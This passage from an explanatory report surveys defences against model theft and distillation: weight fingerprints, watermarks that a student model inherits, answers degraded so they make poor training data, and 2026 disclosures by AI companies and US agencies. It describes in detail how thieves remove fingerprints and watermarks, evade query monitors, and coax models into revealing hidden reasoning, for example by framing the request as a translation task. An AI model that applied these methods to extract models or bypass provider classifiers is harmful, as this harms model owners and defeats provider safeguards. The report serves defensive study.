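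The fine-tuning result is weak evidence because nothing in the training pushed the identifier to change. In that respect, the test is like the attack on TrFP with *λ* set to 0. A thief who has read the paper would add a loss term that penalises similarity to the published numbers and retrain the rest of the model to match. Stang and colleagues write that finding a sufficiently different identifier is infeasible, but they didn't test this attack.

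### Rewriting the identifier without changing the model

A thief may be able to evade DNNShield without training anything. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 and DNNShield multiplies its output by 0.5. The thief can change these to −2 and −0.5, and the product is still 1. If the thief does this throughout the model, reversing the sign of any bias too, every answer stays exactly the same but the identifier's similarity becomes −1, so the published comparison would not detect the copy. It would also fail if the thief reversed a random half of the signs, because the similarity would then be close to 0, like that of an unrelated identifier.

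In a fully connected layer, where each neuron has its own weights, the thief can give the identifier any nonzero values, even numbers the thief timestamped before the theft, and adjust the weights to compensate. Convolutional layers are more resistant because they use the same filter at every position in an image. The thief can rescale or reverse a whole channel, but this does not change the pattern of numbers within it.

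An owner who expects this can undo it. In a fully connected layer, multiplying the thief's weights by the thief's identifier and dividing by the original weights recovers the original numbers. In a convolutional layer, the owner can compare each channel separately and ignore its sign and scale. So the problem is a comparison rule that treats two descriptions of the same model as different models, and not necessarily the published identifier.

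Other white-box tests have had this problem. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) showed that a thief can add dummy neurons that leave a model's answers unchanged but stop watermark checks from finding the right weights. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reverses this. It runs sample inputs through the suspect model, finds the redundant channels, and removes them consistently everywhere the model uses them. The program restored the watermark checks in all the paper's tests on image networks. It may not work as well on language models, because it can't carry these corrections through the attention layers they depend on.

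DNNShield's tests include no attack of this kind. TrFP's tests include reordering, which TrFP resists, but not inserting layers that do nothing. TrFP matches layers by their relative depth, so a block of these empty layers near the start of a copy could make it compare the wrong layers. An examiner could delete layers that are obviously empty, but disguised ones would be harder to find. Nobody knows how far this would lower the score. The thief could insert the layers without having any probes, so keeping the probes secret wouldn't prevent the attack.

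### One replaceable secret or none

No published attack appears to name DNNShield, though this may only mean that few people have looked. *CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) compares five passport schemes, but not DNNShield. It also describes a forgery that works on some of those schemes, where someone with the genuine passport computes a very different one that works just as well in the model. DNNShield gives every attacker the genuine identifier, so it would need to withstand the same kind of forgery.

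| | TrFP | DNNShield |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | The probes | Nothing |
| When the owner must act | At any time, even after a theft | Before training |
| Response to a successful attack | Try new probes on the same copy | Improve the comparison, or retrain with a new design |
| Models in the main tests | Language models of about 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Small image classifiers |

DNNShield has no secret that could leak, so the owner can show the evidence as often as necessary. But if a thief finds a way to remove the identifier and the owner can't reverse the removal, every copy of the model already in circulation is vulnerable. An owner using TrFP can respond to some attacks by choosing new texts, which makes keeping 200 probes private worthwhile for a valuable model.

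TrFP's one secret also does little to stop an accused developer from checking the result. The developer can run the published method on texts they choose, and a model that was not stolen should score below 0.5 on those too.

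## Marked outputs that reveal a distilled model

DNNShield's identifier is built into the model's own layers, so a student trained on the model's answers does not inherit it. In ordinary distillation, the student receives only text from the teacher, so any mark must be in that text. Owners can add one with a keyed watermark, which slightly changes how often the teacher uses certain words. If a suspect model's word frequencies are shifted in the same way, it was probably trained on the teacher's answers.

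Keeping the key secret protects less than it seems to, because the thief needs a large amount of marked text to train the student model and can use the same text to estimate the marking pattern that the key was meant to hide.

### How a student inherits a watermark

The most common keyed watermark is the green-list kind described earlier, also called the red-and-green-list scheme. Before the model picks each token, a hash of the key and the last few tokens selects a fixed share of the vocabulary, often half, as the green list. The provider then adds a small bonus to the score the model gives each green token, which makes the model more likely to pick one.

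A bonus of 1 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 2.7. If green and red tokens are equally likely, the chance of green rises from 50% to 73%. If the model is 99% sure of a red token, that chance rises only from 1% to 2.7%. The watermark therefore mostly affects tokens the model was unsure of.

The lists look random, but the same preceding tokens always produce the same list. A student sees the same words favoured after "of the" in thousands of unrelated sentences and learns this preference. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that an owner can detect the inherited preference reliably. The student inherits it only for sequences that appeared in its marked training text, because it cannot infer one sequence's green list from another's.

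This limits how many preceding tokens can determine the list. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained students on 200,000 marked questions and answers and tested their output for the watermark a million tokens at a time. When one preceding token determined the list, the p-value was about 10^-2536. With two it was about 10^-23, and with three it was 0.14, which is no evidence of a watermark. SynthID-Text, a watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, was already undetectable in the student with two preceding tokens. Longer sequences are rarer, so the student has fewer chances to learn which tokens the watermark favors after each one.

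### From word counts to a p-value

To test a suspect model, the owner gives it many pieces of text and uses the key to check whether the next word it produces after each is green. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time and the owner collects 1,000 words. A model that never trained on marked text should produce about 500 green words, but the suspect model produces 560.

An innocent model would reach 560 with a probability of about 0.00008. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a simpler formula that gives an upper limit on this probability:

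p = exp(−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²)

Here *n* is the number of words scored, *g* is the share that were green, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In the example, the formula gives exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.06²), or about 0.0007, which is roughly nine times the exact figure and so errs in favour of the accused. The formula also works when the owner has the suspect's weights and can average the probabilities of green words instead of counting the green words.

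| Words scored | Green | Red | Upper limit on the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 560 | 440 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 5,600 | 4,400 | 5 × 10^-32 |

The preference is equally weak in all three rows, but the owner can prove it by scoring enough words.

Sander and colleagues score each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. Otherwise, if an innocent model repeated one phrase 300 times, a word in it that was green by chance would count 300 times. They also skip combinations that already appeared in the text they gave the model, because that text is usually marked too and an innocent model may copy from it. They found that the p-values were unreliable unless they applied both rules.

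### Fitting the mark to what a student learns

The ordinary watermark gives every green token the same bonus, including tokens that a student would rarely produce. Xu and colleagues' method, antidistillation fingerprinting, concentrates the bonus on tokens from which the student will learn the most about the green list. The owner doesn't know which model the thief will train, so the method uses a small proxy model in its place.

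For each possible next token, the method estimates how much one training step on that token would raise the proxy's total probability of green tokens. An exact answer would take a separate gradient calculation for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a training step acts on each token's score separately and with equal strength, which is exactly true only if training changes nothing but the model's last layer. The adjustment to a token's score is then proportional to

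*q* × (1 − *L*) for a green token, and −*q* × *L* for a red one,

where *q* is the proxy's probability for that token and *L* is its total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "sum" 50%, "tally" 10% and "total" 40%, and the first two are green. *L* is 0.6, so the adjustments are +0.20 for "sum", +0.04 for "tally" and −0.24 for "total". The ordinary watermark would have raised "sum" and "tally" equally.

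In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter teacher answer the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and then trained 3-billion-parameter students on the answers. In one comparison where the teacher was equally accurate with either method, the p-value was 0.09 with the ordinary watermark and 0.01 with the new method. The new method also gave lower p-values at the same text quality on 8,192 prompts from OASST1, a collection of conversations. When the student was the same model as the proxy, the mark barely reduced the student's accuracy, so the thief would have had little reason to suspect it.

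The mark is still fairly weak, and adding it makes the teacher much less accurate. In a larger test, Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones, using settings at which the teacher solved about two thirds of the problems. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% for the same teacher without a mark, though with answers allowed to be twice as long. In the most realistic case, where the owner could only query the student and had guessed the wrong proxy, the new method caught 55% of the marked students without accusing any unmarked one. The ordinary watermark caught 24%. A student trained on far more text would probably carry a clearer mark.

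### When only some of the training data carries the mark

Xu and colleagues suggest that providers could avoid degrading everyone's answers by marking only the traffic they suspect. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked outputs. In their GSM8K test, both marks became harder to detect as the marked share fell. The new method did better across most of the range, but neither gave useful evidence at small shares, even though the marks were so strong that the teacher solved only about half the problems.

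Sander and colleagues got much better results with more data. They trained a student on 100,000 instructions and answers, of which 5% carried an ordinary watermark, and detected the watermark with a p-value below 10^-5. They had access to the student's weights, which made the test much more sensitive.

The result also depended on how well the owner could guess what the thief had trained on. The p-value was around 10^-6 when a thousandth of the owner's stored answers had gone into the student's training data, and below 10^-30 when a tenth had. A query monitor that narrows the search to a few suspicious accounts can therefore strengthen a later watermark test even if it never blocks anyone. But if the provider marks only suspected traffic, a thief who uses padding to get past the monitor will collect unmarked answers.

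### Whether the p-value limits false accusations

In theory, honest models trained on similar unmarked data are safe from the false accusations that dataset inference produced. If a model's word choices are unrelated to the key, its words fall on the green list at the expected rate, whatever its style or subject.

Xu and colleagues checked this with their 100 unmarked students. At every p-value threshold, the share of students they would have wrongly accused was no higher than the threshold itself. However, 100 models are too few to test a threshold much below 0.01, so an owner who reports a p-value of 10^-6 is relying on the proof. The proof's stated conditions require each group of preceding tokens to be different, but omit Sander and colleagues' rule about copying from marked text.

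Even a correct p-value shows only that the student probably trained on marked text, which doesn't prove theft because the developer may have used that text by accident. Sander and colleagues give the example of crowdworkers who use a chatbot to complete their tasks, which puts its answers into data the developer thought people had written.

### What the method, an estimate and the key are worth to a thief

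A thief who knows only that watermarks exist can weaken one, most obviously by having another model reword the training text. The thief can also train the student further on ordinary text, which *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found can remove a learned watermark.

Buying answers from several providers also makes a distilled model harder to detect. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one with a red-and-green-list watermark and one with SynthID-Text. The p-value for detecting the first watermark rose from about 10^-28 to 10^-8, and for the second from about 10^-10 to 0.003. With more teachers, each using a random key, detection became steadily harder while the student's quality stayed about the same.

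An estimate of the green lists does much more damage. Pan and colleagues derived one from the marked text and a student model trained on that text, without the key, the owner's detector or the name of the watermarking scheme. They then used it either to reword the training text before distillation or to correct the student's word choices afterwards. The table shows their results for a watermark that uses the one preceding token to set its red and green lists. The p-values are for 30,000 tokens, and the last column gives the student's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and writing. The student scored 2.64 before distillation.

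| What the thief did | p-value | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^-78 | 3.99 |
| Reworded the training text without an estimate | 10^-7 | 3.40 |
| Reworded the training text using the estimate | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Corrected the student's answers using the estimate | 0.01 | 4.02 |

Targeted rewording, which uses the estimate, removed the watermark but also more than three quarters of the student's improvement. Correcting the answers kept the improvement and took about 4 hours of preparation on eight GPUs, compared with 37 for targeted rewording. Correction works because the watermark depends only on the last token or so, while knowledge depends on the wider context, so a thief can remove the watermark without disturbing the knowledge much.

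Pan and colleagues' claim that both methods thoroughly eliminate the watermark is too strong for the corrected answers. The p-value fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000, as one would expect if a weak signal remained. If the trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 0.00002, so an owner who can make more queries might still detect this student model.

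The thief could apply a stronger correction, but without the key could not run the owner's test to see how much of the mark remains. A thief with the key could compute the p-value and adjust the student until it no longer indicated copying, much as a thief could with MOVE's meta-classifier. Pan and colleagues did not run this experiment. Keeping the key secret therefore still gives some protection after the method is public, but less than keeping a cipher's key secret, because a thief can do most of what the key allows with a rough estimate of the green lists.

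Forgery doesn't require the key either. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* points out that someone could train a model to imitate a watermark and use it to write damaging text that would be blamed on the watermark's owner.

The owner can replace a leaked key without retraining the teacher, because the mark is added as the teacher generates text. Changing the key often would also make each estimate less useful, but it would divide the student's training data among several keys. This resembles Pan and colleagues' test with many teachers, so each mark would probably be harder to detect.

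Antidistillation fingerprinting may share these weaknesses. It uses the same kind of green list, determined by the two preceding tokens, and is designed to make the student learn the list as clearly as possible, which might also make the list easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues tested different ways of training the student but did not test any attempt to remove the mark.

### Answers that make poor training data

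A provider can also alter answers so that a student learns less from them. Some already do this; according to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code showed that Anthropic's Claude Code silently adds made-up tool definitions to some sessions. The best-known research method is antidistillation sampling, on which Xu and colleagues based their fingerprint. Like the fingerprint, it uses a proxy, but it favours tokens that would make the proxy worse at its task. The main target is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer.

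Allouah and colleagues describe the contest as a game. The provider chooses a released model that stays within a distance *ε* of the original, so that users still get good answers. The thief then chooses how much weight to give each released trace, staying within a distance *ρ* of the data as it came. Both distances are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are 0 for identical probability distributions and grow as they differ. If *v*(*x*, *y*) is how much a student gains from trace *y* on problem *x*, the value of the game is

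*V*(*ε*, *ρ*) = min over released models, max over weightings, of the average *v*(*x*, *y*).

Their main theorem gives each side's best response to a fixed opponent. The thief should multiply the weight of each trace by e^(*ηv*), and the provider should multiply its probability by e^(−*λv*), where the two distance limits determine *η* and *λ*. At *η* = 0.5, the strength used in the experiments, a trace worth two units more than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. A second theorem proves that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies. But the defences that Allouah and colleagues tested are based on the rule for a fixed opponent, so they may not be the best against a thief who adapts.

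They compared antidistillation sampling with their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which needs less compute and blends the teacher's predictions with a proxy's. An ordinary student weighted all traces equally, while the adaptive student estimated each trace's value by checking whether training on it would reduce errors on a separate set of problems.

| Test set and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
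|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appeared to lower the thief's accuracy by 23 percentage points, but it lowered the adaptive student's by only about 5, roughly as much as it lowered accuracy for the provider's own users. The adaptive student needed no extra queries and no information about the defence, so keeping the method, the proxy and every setting secret would not have changed the result.

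Simple filters explain only part of the recovery. Discarding traces with stray characters or long runs of one token raised the ordinary student's accuracy by 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling, but it still trailed the adaptive student by nearly 16 points. Libon and colleagues deleted the repetitive passages instead of whole traces, and this alone raised the student's accuracy well above the originally reported figures.

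### Can the distiller tell?

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argue that a defence should be hard to notice, because a thief who recognises damaged traces can filter them out or query the model again. In their version of the game, the provider chooses the training data that maximises the student's error, assuming the thief then picks the best available training method. The data must also stay within a limit on detectability, such as a maximum divergence from the original model's text or a maximum score on a known detector.

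The TARS method deletes whole sentences from a finished trace. It looks for "thought anchors", sentences that receive unusually high attention from later parts of the trace. It deletes expressions of doubt first, then planning, then self-checking. It leaves the final answer alone, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same.

Hartman and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the altered text can diverge from normal text. If each token depends only on the previous *m* tokens, every token always has a probability of at least *γ* (here a minimum probability, not the size of a green list), and *k* separate stretches are missing, then

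divergence ≤ *k* × *m* × log(1/*γ*).

If the choice of deletions depends on the text, as it does in TARS, the limit also includes a term for how strongly the deletions and the text are related. The theorem shows that detectability grows at most in proportion to the number of deletions, but it doesn't show that the deletions are hard to detect. With 5 deletions, a memory of 100 tokens and a minimum probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit on divergence is about 3,450, whereas two kinds of text are reliably hard to tell apart only when their divergence is well below 1.

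The measurements are mixed. On MATH, ten deletions raised the traces' surprise, as measured with another language model, by 46%, while antidistillation sampling raised it by 7% at most. TARS kept more of the original vocabulary and meaning, but the thief can't measure this without the unaltered trace and can measure surprise directly. About 60% of the traces from antidistillation sampling contained obvious repetition, compared with about 1% of normal traces and of those from TARS. Hartman and colleagues did not train a detector to recognise TARS.

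One test simulated a thief who asked each question four times and kept the longest correct answer. This raised the student model's accuracy from 7.9% to 11.0% against antidistillation sampling, but left it at 11.9% against TARS. Even after the attack, the student learned slightly more from TARS's traces than from those produced by antidistillation sampling. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects, TARS did not reduce the students' accuracy.

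A thief who has read the paper also knows which kinds of sentence TARS removes. Allouah and colleagues cite work in which a separate model reconstructs detailed reasoning from summaries and answers. A similar model might fill the gaps, even if the thief did not know which traces the provider had altered or how many sentences it had removed.

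## What AI companies disclosed, withheld and leaked about distillation defences in 2026

Companies that sell access to the most capable models rarely publish their defences in enough detail for others to attack them, though researchers usually do. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies published accounts of large distillation campaigns, and they described the distillers' methods much more fully than their own detectors.

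### February: sample prompts and suspects

The first accounts were brief. Google complained that a campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests in an attempt to copy it, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On 12 February OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, The Deep View reported in *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

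Anthropic gave far more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

According to the post, the accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and metadata in other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also published an approximate version of a prompt it had seen many times, with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill,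 suggest distillation.

Anthropic did not publish what its classifiers measure, how the measurements are weighted, the score at which it bans an account, or how often it bans accounts by mistake. It gave no reason for leaving these out, though it said it published the rest "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". Anthropic only described the evidence, so no one outside the company could repeat the analysis.

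The post gave distillers part of the detection method, and how much this helps them depends on how hard each signal is to remove. A distiller can easily stop using one payment card for many accounts. But a distiller who wants to copy Claude's coding ability must ask a great many coding questions, even knowing that Anthropic looks for concentrated volume. Anthropic disclosed both kinds of signal, though it could have kept the easily removed kind private and still explained what distillation looks like.

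The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, released its *Issue Brief* (2026) on the same day. The brief classifies the ways of extracting a model's reasoning. A distiller can ask for the reasoning directly, ask the model to correct someone else's, or ask it to explain how it grades an answer. The brief names no suspects, includes no detector settings and gives no reason for omitting them.

It points out that honest users do all these things too. A teacher might ask a model to explain a grade, for example. So the type of request can't identify a distiller by itself, and a detector also has to consider volume and coordination. The company then has to set a threshold for suspicious activity, and none of the February accounts disclosed that kind of setting.

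### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March Anthropic accidentally revealed a hidden defence when it uploaded the readable source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to NPM, a platform where developers share software. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak contained around 500,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files. The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model.

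The blogger alex000kim read the code that day and described a setting called "anti-distillation". Claude Code works by calling tools, for instance to run a command. When the setting is on, Claude Code sends Anthropic's server a request to add definitions of made-up tools to Claude's instructions. Anyone who records the traffic to train a rival model will also record these fake tools, which spoils the training data.

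The code also contained a second defence. The server could replace the text Claude writes between tool calls with a summary, and attach a cryptographic signature that it could later use to restore the original. Someone recording the traffic would get only the summaries. At the time of the leak, this defence was active only for Anthropic staff.

The leak therefore revealed that the two defences existed, what they were for and when Claude Code requested them. The decoys themselves and the classifiers that Anthropic had mentioned in February stayed on the server. Anthropic can easily replace the decoys, since the server can invent new tools at any time, but it can't make its use of decoys secret again. As alex000kim wrote, "the strategic surprise can't be un-leaked", even though Anthropic can rewrite the code.

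The two defences also depend on secrecy to different degrees. Decoys work best against someone who doesn't know to look for them. A summary hides the original text even from someone who knows how the system works, unless they can recover the text from the signature. Publishing the code should therefore have weakened the decoys much more than the summaries. In alex000kim's judgement, a serious distiller could have found ways around both within about an hour of reading, and the real protection was probably legal.

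An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The statement did not mention the decoys. A security researcher Nolan consulted thought that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this, which would mean that the normal safeguards had let the file through. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

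Kerckhoffs's practical warning about material that passes through many hands applies here because customers already had the finished version of Claude Code on their computers. It was hard to read but not encrypted, so a patient engineer might have found the setting without the leak.

The leak would make a good natural experiment because distillers learned about a hidden defence on a known date, but no one appears to have published results. Anthropic could compare suspected distillers' behaviour before and after 31 March. It could also check whether rival models try to call the made-up tools, which would suggest that their makers had trained them on recorded sessions. Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns, but these mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, and no public evidence connects them to the leak.

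### September: more names and one stated reason for secrecy

On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The advisory lists many of the models the companies copied from and the skills they wanted.

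It also lists signs for American companies to look for: heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. The agencies' summary of this advice contains no thresholds and gives no reason for their absence. Thresholds would be of limited use to other companies anyway, since normal usage differs between services.

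The agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, an approach researchers had already tested in several forms. Publishing this advice warns distillers to expect altered answers, although the agencies say distillers were already checking for them.

Two days later Anthropic released a report on misuse of its models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million exchanges in five distillation campaigns. It attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. Anthropic hoped the report would help other developers "recognize similar patterns on their own platforms".

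The report even quotes an attack in which a distiller tried to get Claude's full reasoning, instead of the summary users normally see, by presenting the request as a translation job. Publishing the wording helps other companies test their models. This distiller already knew the wording, but others might not have. By October, Anthropic was reporting that its classifiers blocked attempts to have Claude translate its reasoning.

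OpenAI described a different method on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It hides its models' full reasoning and gives developers an encrypted copy. The distillers moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. They "did not break our encryption", OpenAI wrote, because the model decrypted the reasoning for them.

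Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, for the news site CyberScoop, that OpenAI first saw a low level of activity from the distillation campaign on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the campaign.

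OpenAI disclosed the trick about two months later, after fixing the bug that made it possible. This is close to normal practice in computer security, where companies describe a flaw once a fix is available. But OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same weakness, so the post may have helped distillers targeting those models.

OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity. Johnson wrote that the post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for this. When CyberScoop asked for more, OpenAI said it was not sharing additional information "for security reasons". That was more of an explanation than Anthropic gave in February. But OpenAI didn't say whether it was worried about revealing details of its detector, which could help distillers evade it, or details of its attribution, which could help them hide who they are.

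### October and November: publishing rules and results

Anthropic published much more about its defences on 12 October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It reported "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that this reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

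Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the count would fall if some distillers switched to a method it can't detect, even though the copying continued. The figure also covers only Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), but distillers reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms too.

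One of the new methods doesn't need to be secret. When a developer uses Claude through its API, Anthropic returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the developer sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking* that users had been able to edit the conversation before the block and then get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The system now checks that the block comes with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails or, if the developer chooses, continues without the block.

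Kerckhoffs's principle favours this kind of defence, because a distiller who knows the whole rule still has to get past the check. Anthropic could hardly have kept the rule secret, since honest developers whose software edits earlier messages had to change that software. Anthropic also gave away little by describing the distillers' technique, which it called "publicly documented".

The same document did reveal that on four models the rule covered only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so distillers could see that older accounts were more useful to them. Anthropic said it had started with new accounts because most of the abuse came from them. It applied the rule to every account on its next two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

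The rule can't stop someone from persuading Claude to reveal its reasoning in an unedited conversation. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier for that, and has kept its features, weights and thresholds private. It did publish the false positive rate, which 许 (2026) gives as below 0.1% in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A developer who sends 100,000 legitimate requests might have up to 100 of them blocked, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests.

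A classifier's error rate is useful to honest users and gives distillers almost no information about how to evade the classifier, so it is hard to see a security reason for withholding it.

许 also reports that Anthropic said it disclosed its methods to show other companies that effective defence was possible, because distillers who can't copy one model will move to a less protected one. Anthropic added that companies have an incentive to do nothing, since defence is expensive and distillers are paying customers. It had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic.

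OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes similar defences. GPT-6.2 ties its reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards later reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs. The output check also covers the values the model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak through them without appearing in the answer.

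OpenAI also published test results, which 日本時事新聞 reports in detail. Six AI models attacked the target, trying to extract its reasoning about either an earlier question or the current one, and adapted their approach to its replies.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with the new defences |
|---|---|---|
| About an earlier question | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% succeeded |
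| About the current question | 22.9% succeeded | 0.9% succeeded |

If the first row's rates had applied to each of the 16,000 suspicious prompts from July, about 8,600 would have succeeded against the older defences and 32 against the new ones. This is only an illustration, because July's distillers were attacking earlier models, and the published rates are averages, while a persistent distiller would find the method that works best and keep using it.

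The attackers in this test had only the information that an outside user would have, so the test shows how well the defences work while their configuration is secret, not what would happen if the classifiers leaked. OpenAI could measure this by giving its attacking models the classifiers' scores and thresholds and running the test again. The difference between the two results would be a direct estimate of how much protection the secrecy adds.

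OpenAI did not publish how often its defences block legitimate requests, and 日本時事新聞 gives no reason. The 0.2% is hard to interpret without this false positive rate, since a system that refused every question about reasoning would do even better.

### What hiding the reasoning is worth

Both companies also published experiments on how much worse a student model performs when it trains on summaries of the teacher's reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic's student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after training on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% after training on summaries.

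OpenAI tested the student models on two cybersecurity benchmarks. With the largest allowance for reasoning, the student trained on full text outscored the one trained on summaries, by 36.0% to 26.2% on ExploitBench and by 38.4% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro. But with a much smaller allowance, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, by 18.0% to 13.6%.

Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a distilled model worse at some tasks but doesn't prevent distillation. A distiller can still collect the answers and summaries that every customer sees, and to stop this the companies rely on the detectors they say least about.

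### How real distillers adapt

The clearest example of speed is in Anthropic's February account. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch shows that the operation was flexible, but it isn't evidence of evasion, because MiniMax wanted the better model.

After Anthropic banned some distillers' accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. A White House memo in April described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The number of queries sent from each account varies greatly between campaigns. The Alibaba figures below come from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

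| Campaign | Suspicious exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, whole campaigns | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in one day |
| Reasoning extraction from OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | About 4,000 | 4 in two days |

A monitor that examines one account at a time would have had plenty of data on Alibaba but almost none on the July campaign against OpenAI. PRADA needs more than 100 queries before it starts testing, and FDINet's smallest batch was 50. To detect accounts that send only four suspicious prompts each, a company has to judge each prompt separately or work out which accounts belong together.

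Padding is also cheaper in practice than in the experiments. In the tests on PRADA and FDINet, the thief paid for every harmless query. Anthropic described a proxy network (a business that resells access to AI models) that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with its other customers' requests. Those customers pay for their own queries, so the distiller gets the padding for free, and the cost multiples measured in the experiments don't apply to such a network.

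Some distillers may not need to query the model. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of other reporting, mentions that some bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. The provider would see only queries from ordinary customers, so no query monitor setting would catch these distillers.

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, distillers spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single company sees the whole campaign. If one route is blocked, their software automatically switches to another. The agencies say distillers also use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", which suggests that they test the answers they collect for signs of tampering. The agencies don't explain how these tests work or how often they succeed, but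 a company that secretly degrades its answers should assume that some distillers will notice.

None of this shows that distillers learned anything from the companies' publications. They could have learned most of what they know about the defences from bans and refusals, as the attackers in Feng and colleagues' experiments learned from rejected queries. Public accusations don't seem to have deterred them. Anthropic named Moonshot in February, and OpenAI linked people working for Moonshot to a campaign in July.

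### What withholding costs

Johnson's complaint about missing evidence matters because the accused deny the charge, and without evidence outsiders have little to judge by except the two sides' reputations. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

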